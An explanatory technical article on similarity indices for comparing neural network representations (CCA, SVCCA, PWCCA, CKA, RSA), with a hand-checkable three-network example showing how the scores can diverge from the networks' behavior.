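# Reliability of CKA and other similarity measures for comparing neural networks

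## What is compared when two networks are compared

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers made up of neurons, each of which outputs one number, its activation. A similarity index takes the activations of two networks, or of two layers in one network, on the same inputs and returns a single score. The best-known indices are canonical correlation analysis (CCA) with its variant SVCCA, centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the Procrustes distance. Model stitching, a related method, tests whether the late layers of one network can use the activations of another as input. Researchers use such scores to argue that two models have learned the same thing, or that further training has changed a model a little or a lot.

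The approach comes from neuroscience. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) addressed how to relate the units of a computational model to brain recordings when nobody knows which unit corresponds to which recorded cell or patch of tissue. It proposed tabulating the distance between responses to each pair of stimuli, separately for model and brain, and then comparing the two tables. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, applied CCA to trained networks, and Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA, which soon became the usual choice. Criticism grew from 2021 on. Ding and colleagues removed enough low-variance directions from representations to reduce the accuracy of a classifier trained on them, and CKA did not detect the loss. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity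 Measure in Deep Learning*, raised and lowered CKA scores while keeping the networks' outputs nearly the same. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, argue that the whole debate concerns formulas and neglects the choice of inputs, which comes before any formula.

Similarity measures have gained many uses. Kornblith and colleagues asked whether networks with different random starting weights learn similar representations, and which layer of one architecture corresponds to which layer of another. Raghu and colleagues compared layers during training with their final state and found that those near the input settle first. Others have used CKA to compare vision transformers with convolutional networks, or to find which layers are responsible when a model forgets an old task while learning a new one. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines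 the idea that models converge on similar representations as they grow, even across vision and language. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compares CKA scores between pairs of language models with how the models behave together. Researchers still compare models with brain regions, and more recently they have also compared models before and after fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network).

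### The activation matrix

Every one of these comparisons starts from an activation matrix, a table with n rows and d columns that records how the d neurons in one layer respond to n inputs. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one input, so the matrix describes n points in a d-dimensional space. Each column holds one neuron's responses to all the inputs. Raghu and colleagues work with the columns, treating a neuron as a vector with n entries and a layer as the subspace that its neurons' vectors span. Here, "representation" means the activations of one layer in response to a set of inputs.

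The second network gets the same inputs in the same order. Its layer may have a different number of neurons, but row 12 must refer to the same input in both matrices, since the matrices have only their rows in common.

In some architectures, researchers must choose what each row represents. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position of an image. With 1,000 images, 64 filters and an 8 by 8 grid of positions, using a row for each position of each image gives a 64,000 by 64 matrix, while using one row per image gives a 1,000 by 4,096 matrix. Raghu and colleagues recommend a row per position when both matrices come from the same layer, because the positions correspond, and a row per image otherwise. In language models, a row may represent a token (a word or piece of a word) or a whole prompt. In neuroscience, it usually represents an average over repeated trials.

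The next step is to center each column by subtracting its mean, so that each neuron averages zero over the inputs. Activations of 7, 8 and 9 become −1, 0 and 1. This removes a constant offset, which does not distinguish one input from another and which the next layer's bias terms can absorb. Most indices assume centered columns. Centering also makes the matrix's values depend on which inputs were chosen, because a different selection has different means.

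### Why neurons cannot be paired off

The numbering of neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, swaps two columns of the activation matrix without changing what the network computes. The simplest comparison, which correlates neuron 1 of one network with neuron 1 of the other, neuron 2 with neuron 2, and so on, therefore fails for separately trained networks.

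*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues, by architecture, the changes to a network's weights that leave its output the same. In networks built on ReLU, which passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, a neuron's scale is as arbitrary as its position in the layer, because one can multiply its incoming weights by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3 without changing the output. Two purely linear layers allow even more freedom, since any invertible matrix can be inserted between them if the next layer's weights include its inverse.

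Rotating the activations of a ReLU layer before the nonlinearity mixes its neurons in a way that the next layer generally cannot undo. In a transformer, however, one can rotate the states passed from block to block without changing the output. *QuaRot* (2024) relies on a theorem by Ashkboos and colleagues that allows these states to be multiplied by any orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), provided the neighboring weights are adjusted to compensate. The theorem holds because the normalization step, RMSNorm, divides each state by its length, which a rotation does not change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean over neurons, which singles out one direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a network with LayerNorm must therefore first be rewritten in an equivalent RMSNorm form.

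If two networks differed only in the order and scale of their neurons, one could compare them by finding the best pairing of neurons and correlating each pair. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) tried this with four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and reached accuracies between 58.65 and 58.84 percent. In the first layer, the best-matched neurons correlated at close to 1 and the worst at about 0.3. Groups of neurons spanned similar subspaces in different networks, but the individual neurons spanning them differed. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) found almost no single neurons or small groups that matched.

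Later work on language models found matches for only a minority of neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five training runs of the same model over 100 million tokens. It counted a neuron as universal if its best correlations with neurons in the other runs were, on average, more than 0.5 higher than its best correlations with randomly rotated neurons. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this criterion, and in GPT2-small about 4 percent did. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) studied models of up to 30 billion parameters and counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. The matched share shrinks as models grow, because the number of matches grows roughly as the total number of neurons to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Ten times as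 many neurons therefore give only three to five times as many matches. According to *Complete or Sparse* (2026), the neurons most likely to have a counterpart in another model are those that respond cleanly to a single concept. Matching can therefore help compare a small, unrepresentative set of neurons, but it reveals little about the layer as a whole.

Fine-tuning is an exception because a fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights. Neuron 17 in the fine-tuned model began as neuron 17 in the original, so comparing the two directly at least makes sense.

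### What an index should disregard

The coordinates are partly arbitrary, so an index should give the same score when only the arbitrary part changes. An index is invariant to a change in the activations if its score stays the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes six groups of such changes, which differ in how they affect the arrangement of the inputs as points in space.

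| Change to the activations | Distances between inputs | Angles between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | kept | kept |
| Rotation or reflection | kept | kept |
| One scale factor for the whole matrix | all multiplied by that factor | kept |
| Adding a constant to each neuron | kept | not kept in general |
| Any invertible linear map | not kept in general | not kept in general |
| Invertible linear map plus constants | not kept in general | not kept in general |

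Some of these groups contain others. Reordering is a special case of rotation and reflection, which are special cases of an invertible linear map. An index that is invariant to more of these transformations can detect fewer real differences.

Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about which transformations a similarity measure should ignore. Raghu and colleagues argued that it should ignore any invertible linear map, because a following linear layer can undo one. Kornblith and colleagues raised two objections. First, if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, invertible maps can turn any representation of full rank into any other, so the measure gives them all the same score. Second, the variance along a direction carries information. Gradient descent learns first along directions of high variance, and networks with different starting weights develop similar large principal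 components (the orthogonal directions of a representation, ordered by variance). They therefore settled for invariance to rotation, reflection and overall scale. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the usual rationale, which is that researchers often care more about distances and angles between responses than about the tuning of single neurons.

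The drawback of this solution is that an index like CKA has to be sensitive to the rescaling of individual ReLU neurons, even when the network's output does not change. This follows from another observation by Kornblith and colleagues, that every invertible linear map is a rotation or reflection, then a rescaling of each axis, then another rotation or reflection. An index invariant to both rotation and the scale of individual neurons would therefore be invariant to every invertible linear map, and both objections would apply to it.

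### Geometry, information and behavior

People who report a high similarity score may mean any of three things by it, and the evidence needed for each is different.

People who call two networks similar may mean that their representations have the same geometry, so that inputs close together in one are also close together in the other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that similarity indices preserve different relations among the inputs, so a rise in one score does not imply convergence in every aspect of the geometry.

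They may mean that the same information is present. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this precise with conditional mutual information. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ hold the same information about a target Y if neither adds anything once the other is known:

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0.

If two representations carry the same information about the input, they also carry the same information about every task whose answer the input determines. The converse does not hold, because two networks can both keep what a task requires and discard different details. Almudévar and Ortega add that information is usable only relative to a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Two representations that differ in what a linear classifier can extract may be equivalent for a more flexible predictor.

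Finally, they may mean that the networks behave alike. Klabunde and colleagues call agreement in outputs functional similarity and reserve the term representational similarity for comparisons of activations. Almudévar and Ortega instead use "functional" for equal information about a task, which concerns what an ideal reader could output rather than what the networks do output. Outputs are easier to compare than activations because the column for "cat" stands for "cat" in both networks. Invariance to column order would be harmful here, since an index with that property would rate two classifiers as equivalent even if they assigned full probability to different classes.

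Activations and behavior are only loosely related. If two networks produce different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes entirely from the final classification layer. Matching outputs do not show that the representations match, and the outputs may match only because the test inputs were easy.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) examines how loosely a network's function and its representational geometry can be connected. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and obtained six solutions in two families. They then enlarged the networks without changing the function, for example by adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero, duplicating it and scaling up the copies.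 They measured geometry with the Gram matrix, the n-by-n table of inner products between the activations of every pair of inputs. Networks computing the same function could have almost uncorrelated Gram matrices, and networks computing different functions could have highly correlated ones. For networks with one hidden layer, choosing the weights with the smallest norm makes the geometry unique under suitable conditions, and each feature is then weighted by its contribution to the function. Whether ordinary training comes close enough to those conditions has to be tested empirically.

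### Three small networks

An example small enough to check by hand shows the same separation, and the later sections will return to it. There are four inputs and three patterns of response over them:

u1 = ½(1, 1, −1, −1)

u2 = ½(1, −1, 1, −1)

u3 = ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

The patterns are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and the inner product of any two is zero. Each also sums to zero, so matrices built from them need no centering. Network A has the neurons 10·u1 and 1·u2, network B has 10·u1 and 1·u3, and network C has 1·u1 and 10·u2. Each network outputs the sign of its second neuron.

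| Input | A: neurons 1, 2 | A: output | B: neurons 1, 2 | B: output | C: neurons 1, 2 | C: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 0.5 | + | 5, 0.5 | + | 0.5, 5 | + |
| 2 | 5, −0.5 | − | 5, −0.5 | − | 0.5, −5 | − |
| 3 | −5, 0.5 | + | −5, −0.5 | − | −0.5, 5 | + |
| 4 | −5, −0.5 | − | −5, 0.5 | + | −0.5, −5 | − |

A and C agree on every input. A and B disagree on inputs 3 and 4, half of the set.

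Geometrically, however, A is closer to B than to C. In all three networks the four inputs sit at the corners of a rectangle with sides 10 and 1, and the networks differ only in which input is at which corner. From A to B, inputs 3 and 4, which are 1 apart, swap corners, and no distance between two inputs changes by more than about 0.05. Inputs 1 and 3, however, are 10 apart in A and 1 apart in C. The first neuron of A accounts for about 99 percent of the variance, but the output does not depend on it.

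A and C contain the same information even for a linear decoder, because dividing A's first column by 10 and multiplying its second by 10 gives C. Whether A and B contain the same information depends on the decoder. A linear decoder cannot recover B's second neuron from A, because no linear combination of A's neurons correlates with u3, but a decoder that can multiply recovers it exactly, because the product of A's two neurons is 5·u3.

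The activations do not determine the network's behavior either. If A output the sign of its first neuron instead, its output would change on inputs 2 and 3, but its activation matrix would stay the same.

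## Canonical correlation and SVCCA

Networks A and C in the example produce the same two response patterns and differ only in how strongly they produce each one. CCA, which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, scores two such layers as identical because it compares the response patterns that weighted sums of each layer's neurons can produce and ignores how much variance each pattern carries. Two variants, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA, take that variance into account.

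### From two layers to one score

Let X and Y be the centered activation matrices of two layers with d₁ and d₂ neurons, where d₁ ≤ d₂, and suppose for now that there are many more inputs than neurons. CCA finds the weighted sum of X's neurons and the weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly over the inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. The next pair of sums must be uncorrelated with the first pair, and ρ₂ is the highest correlation possible under that condition. The process stops after d₁ pairs because the smaller layer's activations span at most d₁ dimensions.

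A short calculation, which Kornblith and colleagues set out in an appendix, replaces the search:

1. Build an orthonormal basis P for the columns of X. It has d₁ columns of length 1, all at right angles, and their weighted sums are exactly the weighted sums of X's neurons.
2. Build a basis Q for the columns of Y in the same way.
3. Compute M = PᵀQ, which holds the correlation of every column of P with every column of Q.
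4. Take the singular values of M. These are the canonical correlations.
5. Average them: mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … ) / d₁.

Step 4 works because any weighted sum of X's neurons, once scaled to length 1, equals Pa for some vector a of length 1, and any such sum of Y's neurons equals Qb. The correlation between the two is aᵀMb. Its largest possible value is the largest singular value of M. Each later singular value is the largest correlation possible when a is perpendicular to every earlier a, and b to every earlier b. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces spanned by X's and Y's neurons. Some researchers average the squared correlations instead, which gives weak correlations less influence.

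In the running example, the neurons give the bases directly. Network A has the basis u1, u2 and network B has u1, u3. They share u1, while u2 and u3 are perpendicular, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and mean CCA is 0.5. Network C has the same basis as A, so both correlations are 1 and mean CCA is 1. Mean CCA therefore ranks C as more similar to A than B is, which matches the networks' outputs.

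An invertible linear map changes a layer's neurons but not the space they span. The new basis is a rotated or reflected version of the old one, so the singular values of M stay the same. Centering removes any added constants. Mean CCA is therefore invariant to all the changes in the previous section's table.

The mean canonical correlation also does not reflect what the wider layer contains beyond the narrower one, because it averages only d₁ correlations. Raghu and colleagues describe a 50-dimensional layer and two 200-dimensional layers that both contain it. The additional 150 directions are noise in one wide layer and useful in the other. Comparing the 50-dimensional layer with either wide layer gives 50 canonical correlations of 1.

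### More neurons than inputs

Kornblith and colleagues first object that invariance under every invertible map fails for wide layers, which they show with a short proof. Suppose X and Y are n-by-d matrices of rank n, which requires at least as many neurons as inputs. If multiplying the first argument of an index s by any invertible matrix leaves the score unchanged, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every representation Z.

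The proof constructs an invertible matrix that turns X into Y. The n rows of X are linearly independent vectors in a d-dimensional space. Adding d − n rows that span the directions perpendicular to them gives a square, invertible matrix X′. The same extension of Y gives Y′. Now let T = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and X′T = Y′. The top n rows of that equation are XT = Y, and so

s(X, Z) = s(XT, Z) = s(Y, Z).

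When Z equals Y, the index gives the same score for X and Y as for Y and itself, even though X and Y may have nothing in common.

Centering lowers the threshold by one neuron. Centered columns sum to zero, so they lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. n − 1 neurons are therefore enough to fill this space, and all layers that fill it have the same span.

If a layer has 4,096 neurons and the input set has 500 images, the centered columns will normally fill all 499 available dimensions in both networks, so P and Q are bases of the same space and all 499 canonical correlations equal 1. The score would also be 1 for a trained network and an untrained one, or for two tables of random numbers. Shuffling the rows of one matrix, so that they no longer correspond to the same images as the rows of the other, would not lower it. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional layers have more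 neurons than the training set has examples, so collecting more images does not always solve the problem.

The problem fades only gradually as inputs are added. Two 300-dimensional subspaces of a 500-dimensional space must share at least 100 directions. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016), in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support*, use this fact to warn that some correlations equal 1, whatever the data, until the inputs outnumber the neurons of both layers combined. For two layers of 4,096 neurons, that means more than 8,192 inputs. Even then, the estimates are too high. Song and colleagues simulated two sets of 20 variables with true correlations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and the other 17 equal to zero. With 200 samples, the estimates for those 17 were still too large to tell by eye how many correlations were real.

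### Discarding or down-weighting weak directions

Before running CCA, SVCCA reduces each layer to its largest principal components, keeping enough of them to account for a fixed share of the variance, usually 99 percent. Raghu and colleagues regarded many of the low-variance directions as noise. In a 512-neuron layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, they could restrict the output to 25 well-chosen directions and keep nearly all of the network's accuracy. An average over all 512 canonical correlations would mostly reflect directions that this network hardly needs.

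In the running example, truncation reverses the ranking that mean CCA gave. The first neuron in A has 100 times the variance of the second, or 100/101 = 99.01 percent of the total, so a 99 percent threshold keeps u1 and drops u2. The same threshold keeps u1 in B and u2 in C. SVCCA then compares u1 with u1 for A and B, which gives 1, and u1 with u2 for A and C, which gives 0. Mean CCA gave 0.5 and 1, respectively. A and B now score higher than A and C, even though A and B disagree on half of the inputs, because truncation dropped u2, which determines A's output.

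Whether truncation makes the comparison worse depends on how the networks use their activations. If each network instead output the sign of its stronger neuron, A and B would agree on all four inputs, while A and C would agree on only two. SVCCA would then rank the pairs correctly, even though the activation matrices are the same.

The result also depends on how the threshold is defined. Variance is proportional to the squares of the singular values, but the formula in the appendix of Raghu and colleagues adds up the singular values themselves. By that rule, A's first direction accounts for 10/11, or 91 percent, so SVCCA keeps both directions and gives the same scores as mean CCA. If the first neuron were 100·u1 in A and B and the second neuron were 100·u2 in C, the result would reverse under either rule. Anyone who reports an SVCCA score should state which rule the code applies and how many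 directions it kept.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which keeps all directions and weights them. They had compared layers during training with their final state and found that many canonical correlations kept changing long after the network's performance had settled. They then picked out the 100 most stable and 100 least stable directions at the middle of training. The most stable ones stayed stable, while the least stable ones soon lost their correlation, which suggested that the latter were noise.

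PWCCA gives a canonical correlation more weight if its direction accounts for more of the layer's activity. If hᵢ is the i-th canonical direction in X, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the response of neuron j, then

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩| and PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ.

Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial layers with 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. Between 20 and 199 directions carried a shared signal, and the rest carried weaker noise. As the share of signal directions fell, the unweighted mean increasingly underestimated the common structure. PWCCA stayed nearly constant, and SVCCA performed between the two.

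For A and B, the shared direction u1 has weight 10 and the unshared one has weight 1, so PWCCA is 10/11, or 0.91. The weights come from only one of the two layers, and the score can depend heavily on which layer is used. The score for B and C, which also share only u1, is 0.91 with weights from B but 0.09 with weights from C, where u1 is the weak direction.

| Index | Invariant to | A and B | A and C |
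|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | any invertible linear map, added constants | 0.5 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99 percent of variance | rotation, reflection, overall scale, added constants | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA | reordering, overall scale, added constants | 0.91 | 1 |

SVCCA is invariant to other invertible maps only when they leave the retained subspace unchanged. PWCCA is not invariant to rotation because each of its weights is a sum of absolute inner products over neurons, and that sum changes when a rotation mixes the neurons of the layer that supplies the weights. Reordering those neurons does not change the sum, although the survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists PWCCA as not invariant to reordering either. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns PWCCA into ordinary linear regression, whose score is the share of X's variance that Y's neurons can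 predict.

On real networks, the choice between these variants can change a score by more than the differences people usually want to interpret. A tutorial for the SVCCA code, reproduced in notebook.community's *Introduction*, compares the second hidden layers of two networks trained on handwritten digits, using 500 neurons from each and 10,000 test images. Mean CCA is 0.41, PWCCA is 0.72, and SVCCA with 20 directions is 0.73. For random matrices of the same size, the scores are 0.19, 0.19 and 0.04. The tutorial calls PWCCA and SVCCA heuristics. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) reported in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that PWCCA did far better than mean CCA in later benchmarks.

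### Does each layer find its counterpart?

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues devised a test for similarity indices that needs no agreed definition of similarity. If two networks differ only in their random starting weights, each layer of one should be most similar to the corresponding layer of the other. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 89.4 percent. For each layer of each network, they found the most similar layer in every other network and counted how often it was the corresponding one. They excluded the final layer of class scores, leaving nine candidates, so a random guess would be correct about 11 percent of the time.

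They repeated the test with ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers, and recorded the activations at four points within each sublayer. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

| Index | Convolutional network | Transformer, after normalization | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After residual addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
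| CCA, mean | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean of squares | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean of squares | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear HSIC (CKA without normalization) | 22.2 | – | – | – | – |
| CKA, linear | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
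| CKA, RBF 0.2 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| CKA, RBF 0.4 | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| CKA, RBF 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |

The RBF versions of CKA replace the inner product of two inputs with a quantity that falls as the distance between them grows. The number given for each version sets the bandwidth, as a fraction of the median distance, and a smaller bandwidth makes the quantity fall faster.

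CKA's reputation comes from the results in the first column. Linear CKA found the right layer almost every time, while the CCA family did about as well as guessing, or worse. None of the SVCCA thresholds tried revealed the layer structure.

The transformer columns are evidence against a general ranking of the indexes. Every index did far better than chance there, and at three of the four points CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA. The transformer's layers all have the same width, while the convolutional network's do not. Its first layers have 16 filters at each of 32 by 32 positions, or 16,384 neurons if each image is one row, and the last tested layer has 64. *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018), a tutorial on CCA, warns that canonical correlations tend to rise with the number of variables, so one cannot use them to rank comparisons of different sizes. A search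 for the most similar layer ranks such comparisons when widths differ, which favors wide layers whether or not they correspond. The number of rows may also have helped in the transformer test, which used 75,804 tokens. Unequal widths and too few inputs therefore probably explain much of the CCA family's failure in the first column.

The transformer results also show that CCA's invariance discards useful information. Between the first two measuring points, the network multiplies each neuron by its own learned factor. CCA is invariant to this scaling, so both CCA scores stay the same. Linear CKA's accuracy rises from 78.6 to 95.6 percent, so the learned factors contain information about which layer is which, and they are consistent across training runs.

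### Where CCA is still the right choice

CCA is suited to testing whether two layers make the same information available to a linear readout, such as a linear classifier or the next layer's weights. Mean CCA correctly shows that A and C do. However, the readout must be able to amplify weak signals. CCA counts a direction with a millionth of the total variance as much as the one with the most variance, but a classifier with a penalty on large weights could make little use of the low-variance direction.

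PWCCA works best for comparing the same layer across many networks of the same design. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and starting weights, then computed PWCCA for the eighth layer of every pair. The networks fell into five clusters, which almost matched the groups found in an earlier experiment on how well the same networks withstood the deletion of filters. This match is good evidence that the scores reflected real differences between the networks. To keep the number of neurons small, they averaged each filter over all image positions. When they separately compared networks of different widths, they drew 128 filters at random from each so that width alone could not raise the score.

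Sometimes the choice of similarity measure hardly matters. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks on three tasks using SVCCA and CKA, and the networks clustered by architecture with both.

All of this assumes there are enough inputs. When the layers have few neurons relative to the number of inputs, the error in a canonical correlation shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of inputs, according to *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024). The tutorial for the SVCCA code recommends five to ten times as many inputs as neurons, or roughly 20,000 to 40,000 inputs for a language-model layer of 4,096 neurons. Collecting that many is easy when each token counts as an input but laborious when each prompt counts as only one.

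With fewer inputs, truncation becomes necessary, and choosing how many directions to keep takes more thought than accepting a default threshold. Song and colleagues proved that keeping more principal components raises every estimated canonical correlation. Keeping too few loses shared signals, because the components with the most variance within each data set are not necessarily the ones that correlate between data sets. In one of their simulations, with 30 samples of 20 variables on each side, three shared signals were weaker than two unshared ones. Five components gave the best estimates, while more than five overestimated the correlations and fewer underestimated them. Song and colleagues offer statistical tests for choosing the number. A simpler precaution is to compute SVCCA at several thresholds and check whether the ranking of the pairs changes, as it would in the running example.

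## CKA and Procrustes distance

CCA does not account for how much variance each direction has, and it gives any two sufficiently wide layers a score of 1. CKA and Procrustes distance avoid both problems because their scores change when one direction is stretched relative to another. High-variance directions therefore count for more in both measures, and the effect is much stronger in CKA.

### Two forms of linear CKA

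Let X and Y again be the centered activation matrices of two layers. Each entry of the Gram matrix XXᵀ is the inner product of the first layer's responses to two inputs. It is large and positive if the layer responds strongly and similarly to both, and negative if the responses point in opposite directions. YYᵀ is the same size as XXᵀ even if the second layer has a different number of neurons, so one can compare the two matrices entry by entry.

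Linear CKA treats each table as a list of n² numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Comparing neurons instead of inputs gives the same number. The derivation uses the trace (tr), which is the sum of a square matrix's diagonal entries:

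1. Both Gram matrices are symmetric, so ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ).
2. Moving the last factor to the front does not change a trace, so this equals tr(YᵀXXᵀY).
3. YᵀX is the transpose of XᵀY, so the expression is the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY, or ‖XᵀY‖².
4. With Y = X, the same steps give ‖XXᵀ‖ = ‖XᵀX‖ for the denominator.

Therefore

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Each entry of XᵀY is, up to a constant factor, the covariance between one neuron in X and one in Y. The score cannot be negative because its numerator is a sum of squares. Kornblith and colleagues note that linear CKA is equivalent to the RV coefficient, which statisticians introduced in 1976.

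Which form is more efficient to compute depends on whether there are more examples or more neurons. For 50,000 images and 512 neurons, a Gram matrix has 2.5 billion entries, while XᵀX has about 262,000. For 500 prompts and 4,096 neurons, the Gram matrix is smaller.

In the running example, one row of each Gram matrix is enough to compute CKA, because the other rows contain the same four numbers in a different order. The first rows are:

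| Network | Input 1 with 1 | 1 with 2 | 1 with 3 | 1 with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.25 | 24.75 | −24.75 | −25.25 |
| B | 25.25 | 24.75 | −25.25 | −24.75 |
| C | 25.25 | −24.75 | 24.75 | −25.25 |

The cosine between the rows for A and B is 2,500 / 2,500.25, so their CKA is 0.9999. For A and C it is 50 / 2,500.25, or 0.02. Yet A and B disagree on half of the inputs, while A and C agree on all of them.

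### Why the largest directions decide the score

Splitting each representation into its principal components shows where these numbers come from. Let u₁, u₂, … be the response patterns of X's components over the inputs, each scaled to length 1, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances they carry, up to a constant factor. Let v₁, v₂, … and μ₁, μ₂, … be the same for Y. Then XXᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ and YYᵀ = Σⱼ μⱼvⱼvⱼᵀ. Substituting these into the first form gives

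CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²).

The term ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² measures how well one component of X matches one component of Y. The mean squared canonical correlation weights these terms equally, whereas CKA weights each by the product of the two components' variances. If two networks share all their components, a component with a tenth of the largest one's variance contributes a hundredth as much to the CKA score.

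In network A, u1 has variance 100 and u2 has variance 1. The match on u1 between A and B contributes 100 × 100 = 10,000 to the numerator, and the denominator is 10,001. A perfect match between the second components of A and B would have added only 1. A and C share both components, but each has high variance in one network and low variance in the other, so the numerator is 100 × 1 + 1 × 100 = 200.

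Large components often carry what a network has learned. In the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues trained in 2019, the large components shared between separate training runs spanned about 10 dimensions of the 64-neuron layer before the class scores, which matches the number of classes. They also used CKA to find a real defect in a network eight times as deep as the original. More than half of its layers were very similar to the last one, and classifiers trained on successive layers stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

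Large components can also be irrelevant to the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that adding strong noise, spread over many neurons, to one of two identical representations lowers their CKA to at most the order of √(k/n). Here k is the number of dimensions of the noise-free representation and n is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1, although the noisy representation still contains everything the other one does.

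### Other kernels and representational similarity analysis

CKA requires only a table of similarities between inputs, so RBF CKA can replace the inner product with the radial basis function kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²),

which ranges from 1 for identical responses down toward 0. Centering the neurons does not center this table, so one must subtract its row and column means and add back its overall mean.

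Kornblith and colleagues set the bandwidth σ in proportion to the median distance, which makes the score independent of the activations' overall scale. For two inputs exactly the median distance apart, the kernel is 0.46 when σ is 0.8 times that distance, 0.04 at 0.4 times and 0.000004 at 0.2 times. At the smallest of these bandwidths, the score therefore depends almost entirely on close neighbors.

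RBF CKA is uninformative about nonlinear structure when the bandwidth σ is very small or very large. If σ is small enough, each input is similar only to itself, both kernel matrices become the identity matrix, and any two representations without duplicate rows score 1. As σ grows, RBF CKA approaches linear CKA, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/σ², according to *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026). RBF CKA starts to behave almost like linear CKA when σ is roughly the largest distance between inputs.

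An RBF kernel does not help with networks A and B. It depends only on distances between inputs, which are nearly the same in A and B, so the score stays above 0.999 at every bandwidth.

The dependence on distances also connects CKA to representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares tables of such distances. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that the two are largely the same once RSA includes a centering step. The squared distance between inputs i and j is

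Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ,

where K is the Gram matrix. The first term is constant along a row and the second is constant down a column, so subtracting row and column means removes both. The remainder is −2 times the centered Gram matrix. The factor −2 appears in both networks' tables and cancels in the cosine. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine between two centered tables of squared distances. RBF CKA is the same for distances that level off beyond a certain point.

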